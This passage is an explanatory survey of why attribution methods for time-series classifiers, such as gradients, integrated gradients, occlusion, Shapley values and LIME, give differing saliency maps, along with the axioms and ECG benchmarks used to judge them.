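# Non-uniqueness of explanations for time-series classifiers and saliency methods

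## Time-series classifiers, saliency maps and the question of uniqueness

A time-series classifier maps a sequence of measurements, in one or more channels, to a class label. For example, it might map an electrocardiogram (ECG) to a diagnosis, or the noise of an engine to "normal" or "faulty". An attribution method gives each feature of the input a score for its contribution to a particular prediction, and a saliency map shows those scores over the recording, usually as colour. Clinicians and engineers use the map to see which part of the signal produced the label. There are many attribution methods, and they often give different maps for the same prediction.

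In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023) show that four attribution methods gave different maps for the same network and the same heartbeat. They trained a Transformer, a common neural-network design, to recognise right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. They then applied each method to about a second of one patient's ECG and mapped the evidence for and against the diagnosis on two leads, V1 and V2. The method labelled Shapley marked one compact stretch. The KernelShap marks were scattered, with no clear region, and the maps from DeepLift and DeepLiftShap were also less compact than the Shapley map.

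A cardiologist would probably pick the Shapley map, because it marks the feature doctors inspect when they diagnose the condition. That preference is weak evidence that the map describes the network accurately, since a network can reach the right diagnosis in a way no cardiologist would. Turbé and colleagues object to judging maps by expert expectation for the same reason, and instead rank the methods by corrupting the time steps each map marks.

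### What the classifier receives and returns

A time-series classifier takes as input a table of numbers with one row per channel and one column per time step. It computes a score for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020), an early comparison of saliency methods on multichannel series, represents the saliency map as a second table of the same shape, with one relevance value for each channel at each time step.

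Two teams can apply the same saliency method to the same network and get different maps, because one may explain the network's raw class scores and the other its probabilities. A network usually computes the raw scores first and then turns them into probabilities that sum to one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred raw scores for visualising image classifiers, since the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall. Turbé and colleagues explain the probabilities, arguing that raw scores carry little information about how a network tells classes apart.

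A classifier can also rely on patterns that span many time steps. A spike takes up only one or two points, but the double-peaked wave that right bundle branch block produces in lead V1 is a shape, and shifting it by ten steps changes every point under it without changing the diagnosis. A slow rise in temperature over an hour is a trend, which no single reading contains, and a tremor is a frequency. Ismail and colleagues covered some of this range by building artificial classes that differ in value, position or shape. Turbé and colleagues went further with an artificial task in which two of six channels each contain a sine wave 100 steps long, and the class depends on whether the sum of the two frequencies exceeds a threshold. A perfect saliency map over time steps would show where the waves are, but it could look the same for a fast wave and a slow one.

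Some methods compute attributions for segments of a time series instead of individual time steps. *CoLaX* (2026) cuts the series into segments aligned with shapelets, which are short subsequences characteristic of a class. It computes one attribution per segment and assigns that value to every time step in the segment. The resulting map has no signs, so it does not distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it.

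### Five attribution methods and the baseline

Write $s(x)$ for the class score of an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_d$, and $\phi_i$ for the attribution of feature $i$. Gradient saliency takes the slope of the score at the input:

$$\phi_i^{\text{grad}} = \frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan and colleagues reasoned from a linear model, where the size of a feature's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given input, with the gradient of the score as its weights. Their maps show the absolute value of the gradient, which is large where a tiny change to the feature would change the score a lot.

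That can miss the obvious. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a model with one feature whose score climbs from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature is the only reason the score is 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline $x'$: a reference input, preferably one on which the model is neutral, against which to measure contributions. The method travels in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

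$$\phi_i^{\text{IG}} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-feature model with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from the baseline to the input and 0 over the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives the feature an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in score. Integrated gradients always satisfies this property, called completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the class score at the input minus the score at the baseline.

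Occlusion removes something and records what happens. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over photographs and watched the probability of the correct class; when the square hid a Pomeranian's face but left the ball in view, the network's answer became "tennis ball". For a time series the square becomes a stretch of time steps $P$, and the attribution is the drop in score when baseline values replace that stretch:

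$$\phi_P^{\text{occ}} = s(x) - s(x \text{ with } x'_P \text{ in place of } x_P)$$

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Start from the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time in some order, and note how much the score changes when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders. If $v(S)$ is the score with only the features in $S$ present, and $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, then

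$$\phi_i^{\text{Sh}} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods that approximate the Shapley value. Approximation is necessary because a series of 100 steps has more than $10^{30}$ subsets. Programs sample some of the orders in which steps can be added, or first group the steps into segments. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) reports that grouping drastically reduces computation. The choice of classifier sometimes determines the choice of explanation method. For example, the same paper leaves out gradient-based methods because they cannot handle Hydra and MultiRocket, two time-series classifiers that do not use gradients.

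*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple stand-in for the classifier near one input. LIME divides the input into pieces, switches off random selections of them, and records the classifier's score each time. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the attributions. The user decides what counts as a piece, how steeply the weight falls with distance, and how many pieces may have a non-zero coefficient.

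All of these methods except the plain gradient need a value to stand in for an absent feature. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture, but there is no equally natural choice for time series. A line of zeros is easy to use, but a stopped heart produces a flat ECG, so a signal meant to carry no evidence may be strong evidence for some class. Values drawn from other patients' recordings are more realistic, but they include those patients' features.

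An example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows how much the baseline matters. For the model $x_1 x_2$ and the input (1, 1), integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) gives each feature a half. With baseline (1, 0), it gives everything to the second feature, because the first equals its baseline value. A method that fills in missing time steps can draw them either independently of the rest of the signal or conditionally on the steps that remain. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent, but neighbouring samples of a heartbeat are strongly dependent.

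The disagreement in the ECG case is therefore a little less striking than it looks. KernelShap, DeepLiftShap and Shapley sampling all approximate Shapley values, but in different ways, so some of the difference between their maps is probably estimation error. The fourth method, DeepLift, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the features. There is no reason to treat all four methods as equally good.

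### Two windows, four attributions

A small example can be worked out by hand, which avoids estimation error. Suppose a classifier responds to a pattern that may occur in an early window of a recording, a late window, or both. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of the pattern in the early and late windows. The class score is $s = \max(a, b)$, and the label is 1 when $s$ is at least 0.5. The input recording has $a = 1$ and $b = 0.9$, so its score is 1. The baseline has no pattern in either window, so $a = b = 0$ and its score is 0.

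At (1, 0.9) the early window supplies the maximum. A small increase in $a$ raises the score by the same amount, and a small change in $b$ has no effect, so the gradient is (1, 0). For integrated gradients, the points on the line from the baseline are $(\alpha, 0.9\alpha)$. The early window has the larger value along this line, so the average gradient is again (1, 0). Multiplying its components by the distances 1 and 0.9 gives (1, 0).

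Occlusion sets one window to zero at a time. Removing the early pattern lowers the score from 1 to 0.9, and removing the late pattern leaves it at 1, so the attributions are (0.1, 0). Shapley values average each pattern's contribution over the two orders in which the patterns can be added. If the early pattern is added first, it contributes 1 and the late one contributes nothing. If the late pattern is added first, it contributes 0.9 and the early one contributes the remaining 0.1. The averages are (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 for the early pattern and (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45 for the late one.

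| Method | Early window | Late window | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | Change in score per tiny change in the pattern's strength |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | Share of the rise in score when both patterns grow together from the baseline |
| Occlusion | 0.1 | 0 | Drop in score when this window alone loses its pattern |
| Shapley values | 0.55 | 0.45 | Average rise in score when this pattern arrives, over both orders |

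LIME has no single set of values because the coefficients of its linear model depend on how the on-off combinations are weighted, which the user controls by setting the width of the neighbourhood around the original. If all four combinations have equal weight, the coefficients are 0.55 and 0.45, which are the Shapley values. As the weighting concentrates on versions close to the original, the coefficients approach 0.1 and 0, which are the occlusion values.

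Each method's arithmetic is correct, but the methods measure different things, and a reader who takes one row for another can be misled. Removing both windows takes the score to zero, although the occlusion row might suggest that neither matters much. The early and late patterns are redundant evidence. Either is enough for the label without the other, so a method that removes one at a time assigns little importance to either. Both gradient rows assign zero to the late window, although that window alone would keep the score at 0.9 and the label at 1. Exchanging the two strengths, so that the input is (0.9, 1), flips both gradient rows to (0, 1), while the Shapley values only swap places.

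The inventors of these methods knew about the difficulty. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the minimum of two features, with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, because its value determines the minimum, while Shapley values split the credit evenly. They write that it is "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

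Lundberg and Lee tried to use human judgment to choose between explanation methods. They told volunteers a story in which three men scored 5, 4 and 0 on a set of questions and together won $5, matching the highest score, and asked how much of the money each man had earned. Shapley values give $3, $2 and nothing, and the volunteers' answers agreed much better with these than with the rival methods tested. The result is relevant because the story has the same structure as the two-window model, but it measures how people think a prize should be shared. Someone debugging an ECG classifier may instead want to know which stretch of signal would change the diagnosis if it were corrupted, and a fair division is the wrong way to find that out.

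### Four kinds of non-uniqueness

The table shows several methods explaining one prediction of one model differently. "Non-unique explanation" also covers three other situations, and evidence about one often does not apply to the others.

One prediction can have several sufficient feature sets. In the two-window model, either the early or the late pattern is enough to fix the label, whatever happens in the other window. A minimal set of features that fixes the label is called a sufficient reason. The existence of several such sets is a property of the model, and they would exist even if there were only one attribution method.

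The same signal can also have several representations. A Fourier transform rewrites a recording as a sum of frequencies without losing information, so an attribution method can score frequencies instead of time steps. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) compares time and frequency maps for the same models and finds cases where they pick out different features. Part of the paper's explanation is that a method with a baseline favours whatever differs most from it, which among frequencies may just be the one with the largest amplitude. Ribeiro and colleagues had already described a similar problem with images. Selecting image patches cannot explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is not specific to any patch.

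Explanations can also differ because several models are equally accurate. Suppose that the early and late patterns always occur together with equal strength in the training data. A model that uses only $a$, one that uses only $b$ and one that uses the maximum would fit that data equally well, but their maps would differ because they compute different things. Statisticians call a set of such models a Rashomon set. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) reports a case from gene data in which two groups of models agreed on 98.97% of predictions but had different attributions. Duplicating one informative signal in synthetic data was enough to produce the effect, and compressing the real data to remove the correlation between genes eliminated it. A heartbeat recorded on several leads over many beats has at least as much duplication, so one would expect the same effect there. These results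 also suggest that redundant evidence causes two kinds of non-uniqueness, because it gives a single model several sufficient sets and lets training produce models that rely on different ones.

Random variation between runs is a separate issue. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) finds that repeated runs produce different attributions even when the data, model class, method and input are fixed, because both training and the sampling of background data depend on random seeds. The paper's definition of multiplicity includes both sources, but they need to be distinguished here. Retraining produces a different model, whereas sampling noise shrinks with more samples and doesn't show whether the explanation is unique.

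### How often methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) gave the disagreement problem its name and concerns the first of these situations, several methods for one prediction. The study began with interviews of 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw attribution values were not comparable across methods. They instead compared which features came top, in what order and with what sign.

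The researchers built six measures from this. The simplest, feature agreement, takes the $k$ highest-ranked features of each explanation and reports the fraction they share. Stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign, or both, and the other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. The researchers used these measures to compare six explanation methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They tested them on two tables of personal data, a collection of news articles and a set of photographs. They used no sensor recordings, so the figures apply to ECGs only by analogy.

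The methods often disagreed, but the extent varied. For a neural network predicting criminal risk from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several of the people tested. On news articles, the strict rank measures stayed below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both score whole image regions, had a rank correlation of about 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. These pairs differ in method as well as in the units they score, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the units, but it is still a reason to expect less agreement over single time steps than over segments.

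On the tabular data, the gradient-based methods fell into two groups. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different groups disagreed. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure local slope, while gradient times input and integrated gradients multiply slope by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline. Krishna and colleagues suggest that on complex models the methods may miss the true explanation in different ways. Sarpong and Commey would question that inference, because they hold that a disagreement tells us about the model only to the extent that the methods share their baseline, path and way of removing features. The grouping supports their view, at least for the gradient methods.

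In a second study, 14 practitioners had encountered disagreeing explanations in their own work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, and about a third had no way to resolve the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the classifier so that the explanations agree, which lets a developer set the amount of disagreement. Such agreement is poor evidence that the explanations are correct. In the two-window example, the gradient and integrated gradients agree perfectly, but both leave out a pattern that would have produced the label by itself.

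### Three views

One response is that each prediction has a single correct attribution. Someone who holds this view can accept every number in the two-window table and still argue that only one row properly measures contribution, while the others measure something irrelevant. They then have to explain which row that is and why.

Several explanations can also be true at once. In the two-window model, the early pattern alone was enough for the prediction, and so was the late one. A saliency map that has to divide one total between them hides this.

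The third view is that no saliency map establishes how a model behaves. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) supports this view with a theorem. For sufficiently complex classes of models, if one gradient, SHAP or counterfactual explanation rules out nothing beyond what the predictions already ruled out, neither does any finite number of them. The two-window example illustrates the concern. If the linear score $0.55a + 0.5b$ replaces the maximum, then at the input (1, 0.9) the score is still 1, the label is still 1, and the Shapley values are still 0.55 and 0.45. But if the early pattern disappears, the original model's score is 0.9 and its label stays the same, while the linear model's score drops to 0.45 and its label changes.

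## The view that each prediction has one correct attribution

The mathematical argument for a single correct attribution is a proof that only one way of dividing the class score meets a set of fairness requirements. The empirical argument is that saliency maps disagree because some methods are poor, and that researchers can build better ones and test them on data where the correct attribution is known.

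### Four axioms and one division

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the central theorem in 1953. For a classifier, with $v(S)$ again the score when only the features in $S$ are present, his axioms become four requirements on the attributions:

- Completeness: the attributions sum to the score with all features present minus the score with none.
- Symmetry: two features get equal attributions if adding either one to any set that contains neither changes the score by the same amount.
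- Null feature: a feature that never changes the score gets zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions for those two.

Exactly one rule satisfies all four, and it is the average over orders that gives the Shapley value. The proof is short. Any table of scores $v(S)$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of all-or-nothing games, each of which pays 1 if every feature in some group $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. In such a game the features outside $T$ are null, so they get nothing. The features inside $T$ are interchangeable, so they share the payoff equally. Additivity then combines the games. If $c_T$ is the weight of the game for group $T$,

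$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{c_T}{|T|}$$

In the two-window model, the early pattern alone scores 1, the late pattern alone scores 0.9, and both together score 1. So the weights are 1 for the early window, 0.9 for the late window and −0.9 for the pair, where the negative weight corrects the double counting. Splitting the −0.9 equally between the windows gives 0.55 for the early window and 0.45 for the late one. These are the Shapley values in the earlier table, obtained here without averaging over any orders.

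This is a strong argument, because anyone who rejects the attributions 0.55 and 0.45 has to say which axiom is wrong. It also rules out some rival methods. Occlusion fails completeness because it gave the two windows 0.1 and 0, although the score had risen by 1. The plain gradient also fails completeness, for example in the one-feature model whose score levels off before the feature reaches its input value.

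### A second theorem with a different answer

Integrated gradients has its own uniqueness argument. Sundararajan and colleagues consider path methods, which move from the baseline to the input along some route and credit each feature with the change in score that its movement causes. Every path method is complete and linear, and gives zero to a feature the model ignores, but different routes can give different attributions. In the two-window model, raising the early pattern first gives (1, 0), while raising the late pattern first gives (0.1, 0.9).

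To choose a path, Sundararajan and colleagues add a symmetry requirement. Two features should get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the model's output and they have equal values at the input and equal values at the baseline. Their theorem is that the straight line, which integrated gradients uses, is the only single path that guarantees this.

The word "single" matters because averaging over all the routes that raise one feature at a time also treats such features equally. That average is the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this. So two uniqueness theorems lead to different attributions, (1, 0) and (0.55, 0.45), for the same model, input and baseline. The attributions differ because only integrated gradients uses the scores at partial feature strengths.

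### Fixing the baseline and the way of removing features

Shapley's theorem takes the table of scores $v(S)$ as given, but a classifier alone does not determine that table. The classifier needs a value for every time step, so whoever computes $v(S)$ must choose replacement values for the time steps outside $S$.

Suppose that the early and late patterns always have equal strength, which averages 0.5 across recordings. A model reads only the early window, so its score is $a$. The input has strength 1 in both windows. If draws from other recordings replace a missing window, independently of the window that remains, the average score is 0.5 with neither window present, 1 with only the early window and 0.5 with only the late window. The early window then gets an attribution of 0.5 and the late window gets 0. If the replacement instead depends on the remaining window, a late pattern of strength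 1 implies an early pattern of strength 1, so the late window alone also scores 1. Each window then gets 0.25, although the model never reads the late one. Both results satisfy all four axioms, because the axioms apply to the table of scores, which depends on the filling rule.

A defender can exclude the second result by applying the null-feature axiom to the model instead of the table, so that any feature the model ignores must get zero. The remaining objection is that the attribution depends on the baseline, and the best reply is probably that the baseline is part of the question. For example, "Why did this heartbeat score 0.9 when a healthy beat from the same patient scores 0.1?" has one answer once the path or averaging rule is also fixed. The defensible claim is therefore that each fully specified question has one correct attribution, although the saliency maps clinicians see seldom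 come with the baseline and the path or averaging rule specified.

### A 2025 criticism of the axioms

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, examine three of these requirements: completeness for a fixed baseline, zero attribution for ignored features (which they call sensitivity), and linearity. They fix the baseline because completeness for every baseline at once would require the same attributions to sum to different totals, which is impossible.

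They prove that completeness and sensitivity settle the matter when a model depends on a single feature, which must get the whole change in score. Linearity extends this to any sum of one-feature models. Disagreement can therefore arise only where features interact, and the two-window model shows exactly where. Its score can be written as

$$\max(a, b) = a + b - \min(a, b)$$

For the first two terms, any method that meets the three requirements assigns 1 to the early window and 0.9 to the late one. Such methods can differ only in how they divide the last term, −0.9. Integrated gradients assigns all of it to the late window, while Shapley values split it equally between the two.

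For smooth models, Taimeskhanov and Garreau also bound how far such methods can differ. Let the features lie between 0 and 1, and let $x_0$ be any reference point in that range. Then

$$\phi(x) = \nabla s(x_0) \odot (x - x') + r, \qquad \lVert r \rVert \le \frac{L\,d\,M}{2}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature, $d$ is the number of features, $M$ is the model's greatest curvature and $L$ limits how fast the attributions can change as the model changes. A linear model has no curvature, so every method that meets the requirements gives the slope times the distance from the baseline. The paper concludes that these methods are all variants of gradient times input and may share its faults, such as a tendency to trace edges in images. It calls the axioms "overly restrictive".

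For time series, that conclusion seems too strong. The bound grows with the number of features, and a 360-step ECG window has 360. It also grows with curvature, and a smooth approximation of the maximum curves very sharply where the two patterns are equal. The theorem therefore allows integrated gradients and Shapley values to differ substantially. The three axioms seem to restrict attributions too little to support the claim that only one is correct.

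Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose keeping only linearity. They choose attributions for very simple models, which output 1 inside a box of input values and 0 outside, and build every other model from those pieces. In their two-feature example, each feature gets the average score over all values of the other feature. For the two-window input, this rule gives 1 to the early window and 0.905 to the late one. These values reflect that either pattern was nearly enough by itself, but they no longer sum to the change in score. The rule would also give a nonzero value to a window the model ignores. Choosing other attributions for the box models reproduces other known methods, so those methods differ in the attributions they give to the box models.

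An impossibility theorem also applies to complete and linear methods. Critics of saliency maps use it to argue that attributions reveal little about a model's behaviour, which is a separate objection from non-uniqueness.

### Data with a known answer

The empirical argument depends on being able to tell good saliency maps from bad ones. In a planted-feature benchmark, researchers generate noise, insert a pattern that determines the class, and record where they put it. They then train a classifier, apply a saliency method, and compare the map with the recorded locations.

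Let $G$ be the set of planted time steps, and let $K_\tau$ be the set of steps whose saliency, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is at least $\tau$. Precision is the fraction of marked steps that are planted, and recall is the fraction of planted steps that are marked:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{|G \cap K_\tau|}{|K_\tau|}, \qquad R(\tau) = \frac{|G \cap K_\tau|}{|G|}$$

Averaging precision over all thresholds gives AUP, the area under the precision curve, and averaging recall gives AUR, the area under the recall curve. A third score, AUPRC, is the area under a plot of precision against recall:

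$$\text{AUP} = \int_0^1 P\,d\tau, \qquad \text{AUR} = \int_0^1 R\,d\tau, \qquad \text{AUPRC} = \int_0^1 P\,dR$$

AUPRC and AUR can behave differently. Suppose a saliency map gives 0.9 to each of two planted steps and 0.1 to each of eight others. Its AUPRC is 1 and its AUR is 0.9. Halving all the saliency values leaves the ranking and the AUPRC unchanged but lowers the AUR to 0.45. AUPRC is therefore the better measure of whether a method ranks the right steps first. In a long series, a random ranking gets an AUPRC close to the fraction of steps that are planted.

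Ismail and colleagues built 70 such datasets in 2020, combining ten layouts with seven kinds of background signal. Each sample had 50 channels and 50 time steps. In most layouts the class signal was a block of cells raised by 1 in one class and lowered by 1 in the other. The block could stay in place, move between samples, or cover only a few time steps or channels. In some layouts only the block's position distinguished the classes. They trained two recurrent networks, a temporal convolutional network and a Transformer, and reported results for models with accuracy above 95%.

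The saliency methods usually found the right time steps but marked almost every channel at those steps, including channels that were pure noise. The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of saliency method did, and many combinations of the two did little better than a random ranking.

One comparison in the study supports the view that such faults can be repaired. When the researchers treated the same data as an image and trained an ordinary convolutional network on it, the saliency maps separated informative channels from noise. Rearranging the channels into one long series also gave readable maps. The saliency methods could evidently find the signal in some settings, but failed when a temporal network had to handle time and channels together.

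The proposed repair, temporal saliency rescaling, treats time and channels separately. It masks all channels at one time step, recomputes the saliency map and adds up the changes to get a relevance score for that step. For steps that score above a threshold, it repeats the procedure one channel at a time, then multiplies the two scores to get each cell's final value. With the convolutional temporal network and gradient saliency, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.33 to 0.40 for a fixed block and from 0.23 to 0.34 for a moving one. The method required many extra maps per prediction, and the scores were still well below 1.

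### Methods from 2024 to 2026

More recent methods learn from a training set how to explain predictions, instead of applying a fixed formula. A common test of these methods uses 92,511 ECG windows in which the reference answer is the QRS complex, the sharp deflection produced when the heart's main chambers contract.

Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2023) introduced TimeX in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*. TimeX trains a second model to imitate the classifier. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *TimeX++* that the second model may behave like the classifier for different reasons, so their method queries the original classifier. One network assigns every cell a probability of being kept and draws a mask from those probabilities. A second network uses the mask and the original series to produce a complete new series. Training pushes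 this series to resemble the training data and to stay close to a version of the original with noise in the masked cells. It also penalises changes in the classifier's output and masks that are uncertain or fragmented.

The approach is based on the information bottleneck, the principle of finding the smallest part of an input that keeps the information about the label. Liu and colleagues show that this principle alone allows meaningless explanations. Suppose each value in a series is 1 or −1, and the label is 1 exactly when the value at one fixed position is positive. An explainer could display any 1 when the label is 0 and any −1 when the label is 1. Its output would identify the label perfectly while marking an irrelevant position. Having the original classifier label the completed series prevents this.

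TimeX++ had the best AUPRC on all four of its synthetic datasets. On one of them, FreqShapes, it scored 0.89 and TimeX scored 0.83. On the ECG data, with a Transformer as the classifier, TimeX++ scored 0.66, TimeX 0.47 and integrated gradients 0.42. However, the ECG result depends heavily on the penalty that keeps the completed series close to the noise-filled one. Without it, the score fell to 0.15.

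*SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines learned shapelets with Shapley values. It first trains a small set of shapelets to predict the labels and to match stretches of real recordings. In a new recording, the places where a shapelet matches strongly become segments. The method removes a segment by replacing it with a straight line between its endpoints, and computes Shapley values for the segments from the classifier's scores. To save time it considers only combinations of connected segments, so the values are approximate. The final map uses their absolute values and therefore loses completeness.

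*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends TimeX++ to counterfactual explanations, which change the input so that the classifier gives a different class. The aim is to test an attribution by altering only the marked region. On the ECG data, changes concentrated in about 8% of the recording produced the requested class 85% of the time. This result is useful evidence about those changes, but it does not directly confirm the saliency maps, because the framework trains its counterfactual masks with a different objective and a stricter size setting. The attribution scores match those from 2024 to three decimal places on FreqShapes and the ECG data.

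*CoLaX* starts from ShapeX and adds context. A spike may indicate a fault in a steady signal but mean nothing in a volatile one, so the method summarises the whole recording and uses the summary to decide which matching segments to evaluate. It then calculates the segments' Shapley values from the classifier's scores. Its AUPRC averaged 0.89 on four synthetic datasets and fell to 0.64 when the researchers replaced the context-dependent weights with fixed ones.

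The AUPRC values in the table come from Huang and colleagues, except those in the last row, which come from *CoLaX*. In the synthetic data, the number of inserted patterns determines the class, and the patterns are no taller than the background.

| Method | ECG, Transformer | ECG, recurrent network | ECG, CNN | Synthetic, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
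| TimeX | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| TimeX++ | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| ShapeX | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| CoLaX | 0.74 | not reported | not reported | 0.93 |

Someone who thinks each prediction has one correct attribution can cite the steady rise down each column as evidence. If saliency maps disagreed because no single attribution was correct, successive methods getting closer to the reference would be surprising.

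The progress is less uniform than the table suggests. ShapeX still has a higher AUP and AUR than CoLaX on the ECG data. With a convolutional neural network (CNN) as the classifier, integrated gradients outscored TimeX++ on all four of Huang and colleagues' synthetic datasets, in one case by 0.34 to 0.12, but scored clearly lower on the ECGs. A version of CoLaX reached only 0.54 on a two-channel dataset, where separating channels is again a problem.

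### Whether the reference describes the model

A planted mask marks where the signal is in the data, but a saliency map is supposed to show what the model used. An accurate model may use only part of the signal.

Suppose both windows of a recording contain the pattern, but a classifier uses only the early one. A map that marks only the early window describes the model accurately but has a recall of one half, while a map that marks both has full recall even though the classifier ignores the other window.

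Ismail and colleagues concede that a model might not need every informative feature, and in their datasets it could need very few. In the larger blocks, more than 35% of the 2,500 cells, or over 875, carry the signal. With independent Gaussian noise of unit variance, averaging just three of those cells and checking the sign gives the right class about 96% of the time. A classifier could therefore pass the 95% accuracy threshold while ignoring over 99% of the planted block, and a faithful saliency map of that classifier would have almost no recall. Trained networks probably use many more than three cells, but their accuracy doesn't show how many. They may also use the noisy channels, so some of the marks counted as wrong may be accurate.

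The ECG results have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues say they want to explain the model and not the task, yet they score ECG maps against the QRS complex, a reference that comes from medical knowledge about the task. Huang and colleagues use the same reference, but elsewhere they name the P-wave and T-wave, which lie outside the QRS complex, as features that distinguish ECG classes. They also describe the task as detecting atrial fibrillation, for which a missing P-wave is a standard sign. A network that relied on the P-wave would be using a medically valid sign, but an accurate map of that network would score badly. *CoLaX* is more careful and calls the reference regions "domain-informed proxies".

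The ShapeX scores in the table are a further reason for doubt. ShapeX scores 0.72 on ECG for all three classifiers, while integrated gradients scores between 0.42 and 0.50. Huang and colleagues attribute this stability to ShapeX capturing true causal relationships. But one would also expect stable scores if the map mostly described the data, since ShapeX learns its shapelets from the labels and not from the classifier being explained.

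One of the paper's experiments supports that second reading. The researchers used the strength of the shapelet matches directly as the saliency map, without dividing the recording into segments and computing their Shapley values. As described, this map requires no queries to the classifier. Its AUPRC was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for the full method and 0.66 for TimeX++. AUR fell much further, from 0.70 to 0.38, so the segments help to cover the whole QRS complex. But if a map can score an AUPRC of 0.70 without querying the classifier, a score of 0.72 is weak evidence that a map explains the classifier.

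### Data without shortcuts

Defenders can answer by designing data on which no shortcut is enough. Suppose each recording contains two trends, each rising or falling with equal probability and independently of the other, and the class depends on whether they match. Neither trend alone predicts the class. If nothing else in the recording predicts it either, a classifier with near-perfect accuracy must be using both trends, and a saliency map that omits one of them misrepresents the model.

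This reply is good and supports part of the inference, but it does not justify scoring every time step. A model may need only a few points near each end to tell a rising trend from a falling one, so a faithful map could leave most of the planted steps blank. A fairer score would depend on whether the map marks some part of each necessary pattern.

It is also hard to show that a dataset has no shortcuts. Liu and colleagues took their synthetic data from Queen and colleagues and say that its construction guards against shortcuts. Huang and colleagues say nearly the opposite about the same family of datasets. They argue that the planted patterns are much taller than their surroundings, so an explainer can score well by marking extreme values. Both papers cite the same earlier work on shortcut learning. Huang and colleagues' results give their criticism some support, since the AUPRC of TimeX++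 with a Transformer fell from 0.64 to 0.37 when the planted patterns were no taller than the background. However, this result concerns shortcuts for the explainer, not the classifier. One could test for shortcuts in the classifier by deleting one planted pattern from every recording and retraining. If accuracy remained high, the pattern was not necessary.

Even perfect data of this kind would not settle the dispute over axioms, because the uniqueness theorems concern how much attribution each step receives, and a planted mask only marks which steps matter. The mask could show that a saliency map misses a necessary pattern, but not whether two patterns should receive 0.55 and 0.45 or equal shares.

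## The view that one prediction can have several sufficient reasons

An explanation can identify a set of features that is enough to determine the label, rather than divide the class score between features. Often more than one set is enough, and each then correctly explains why the model gave that label.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, surveys the formal version of this idea. Let $c(x)$ be the class the model gives to an input $x$, and let $v$ be the input to explain. A set of features $S$ is sufficient if holding those features at their values in $v$ guarantees the class, whatever values the other features take:

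$$\forall x:\ \big(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \Rightarrow c(x) = c(v)$$

A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if it loses any feature. Logicians also call it an abductive explanation. It answers the question "Why this class?", while a contrastive explanation answers "Why not another class?". A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features $Y$ such that changing only those features can change the class:

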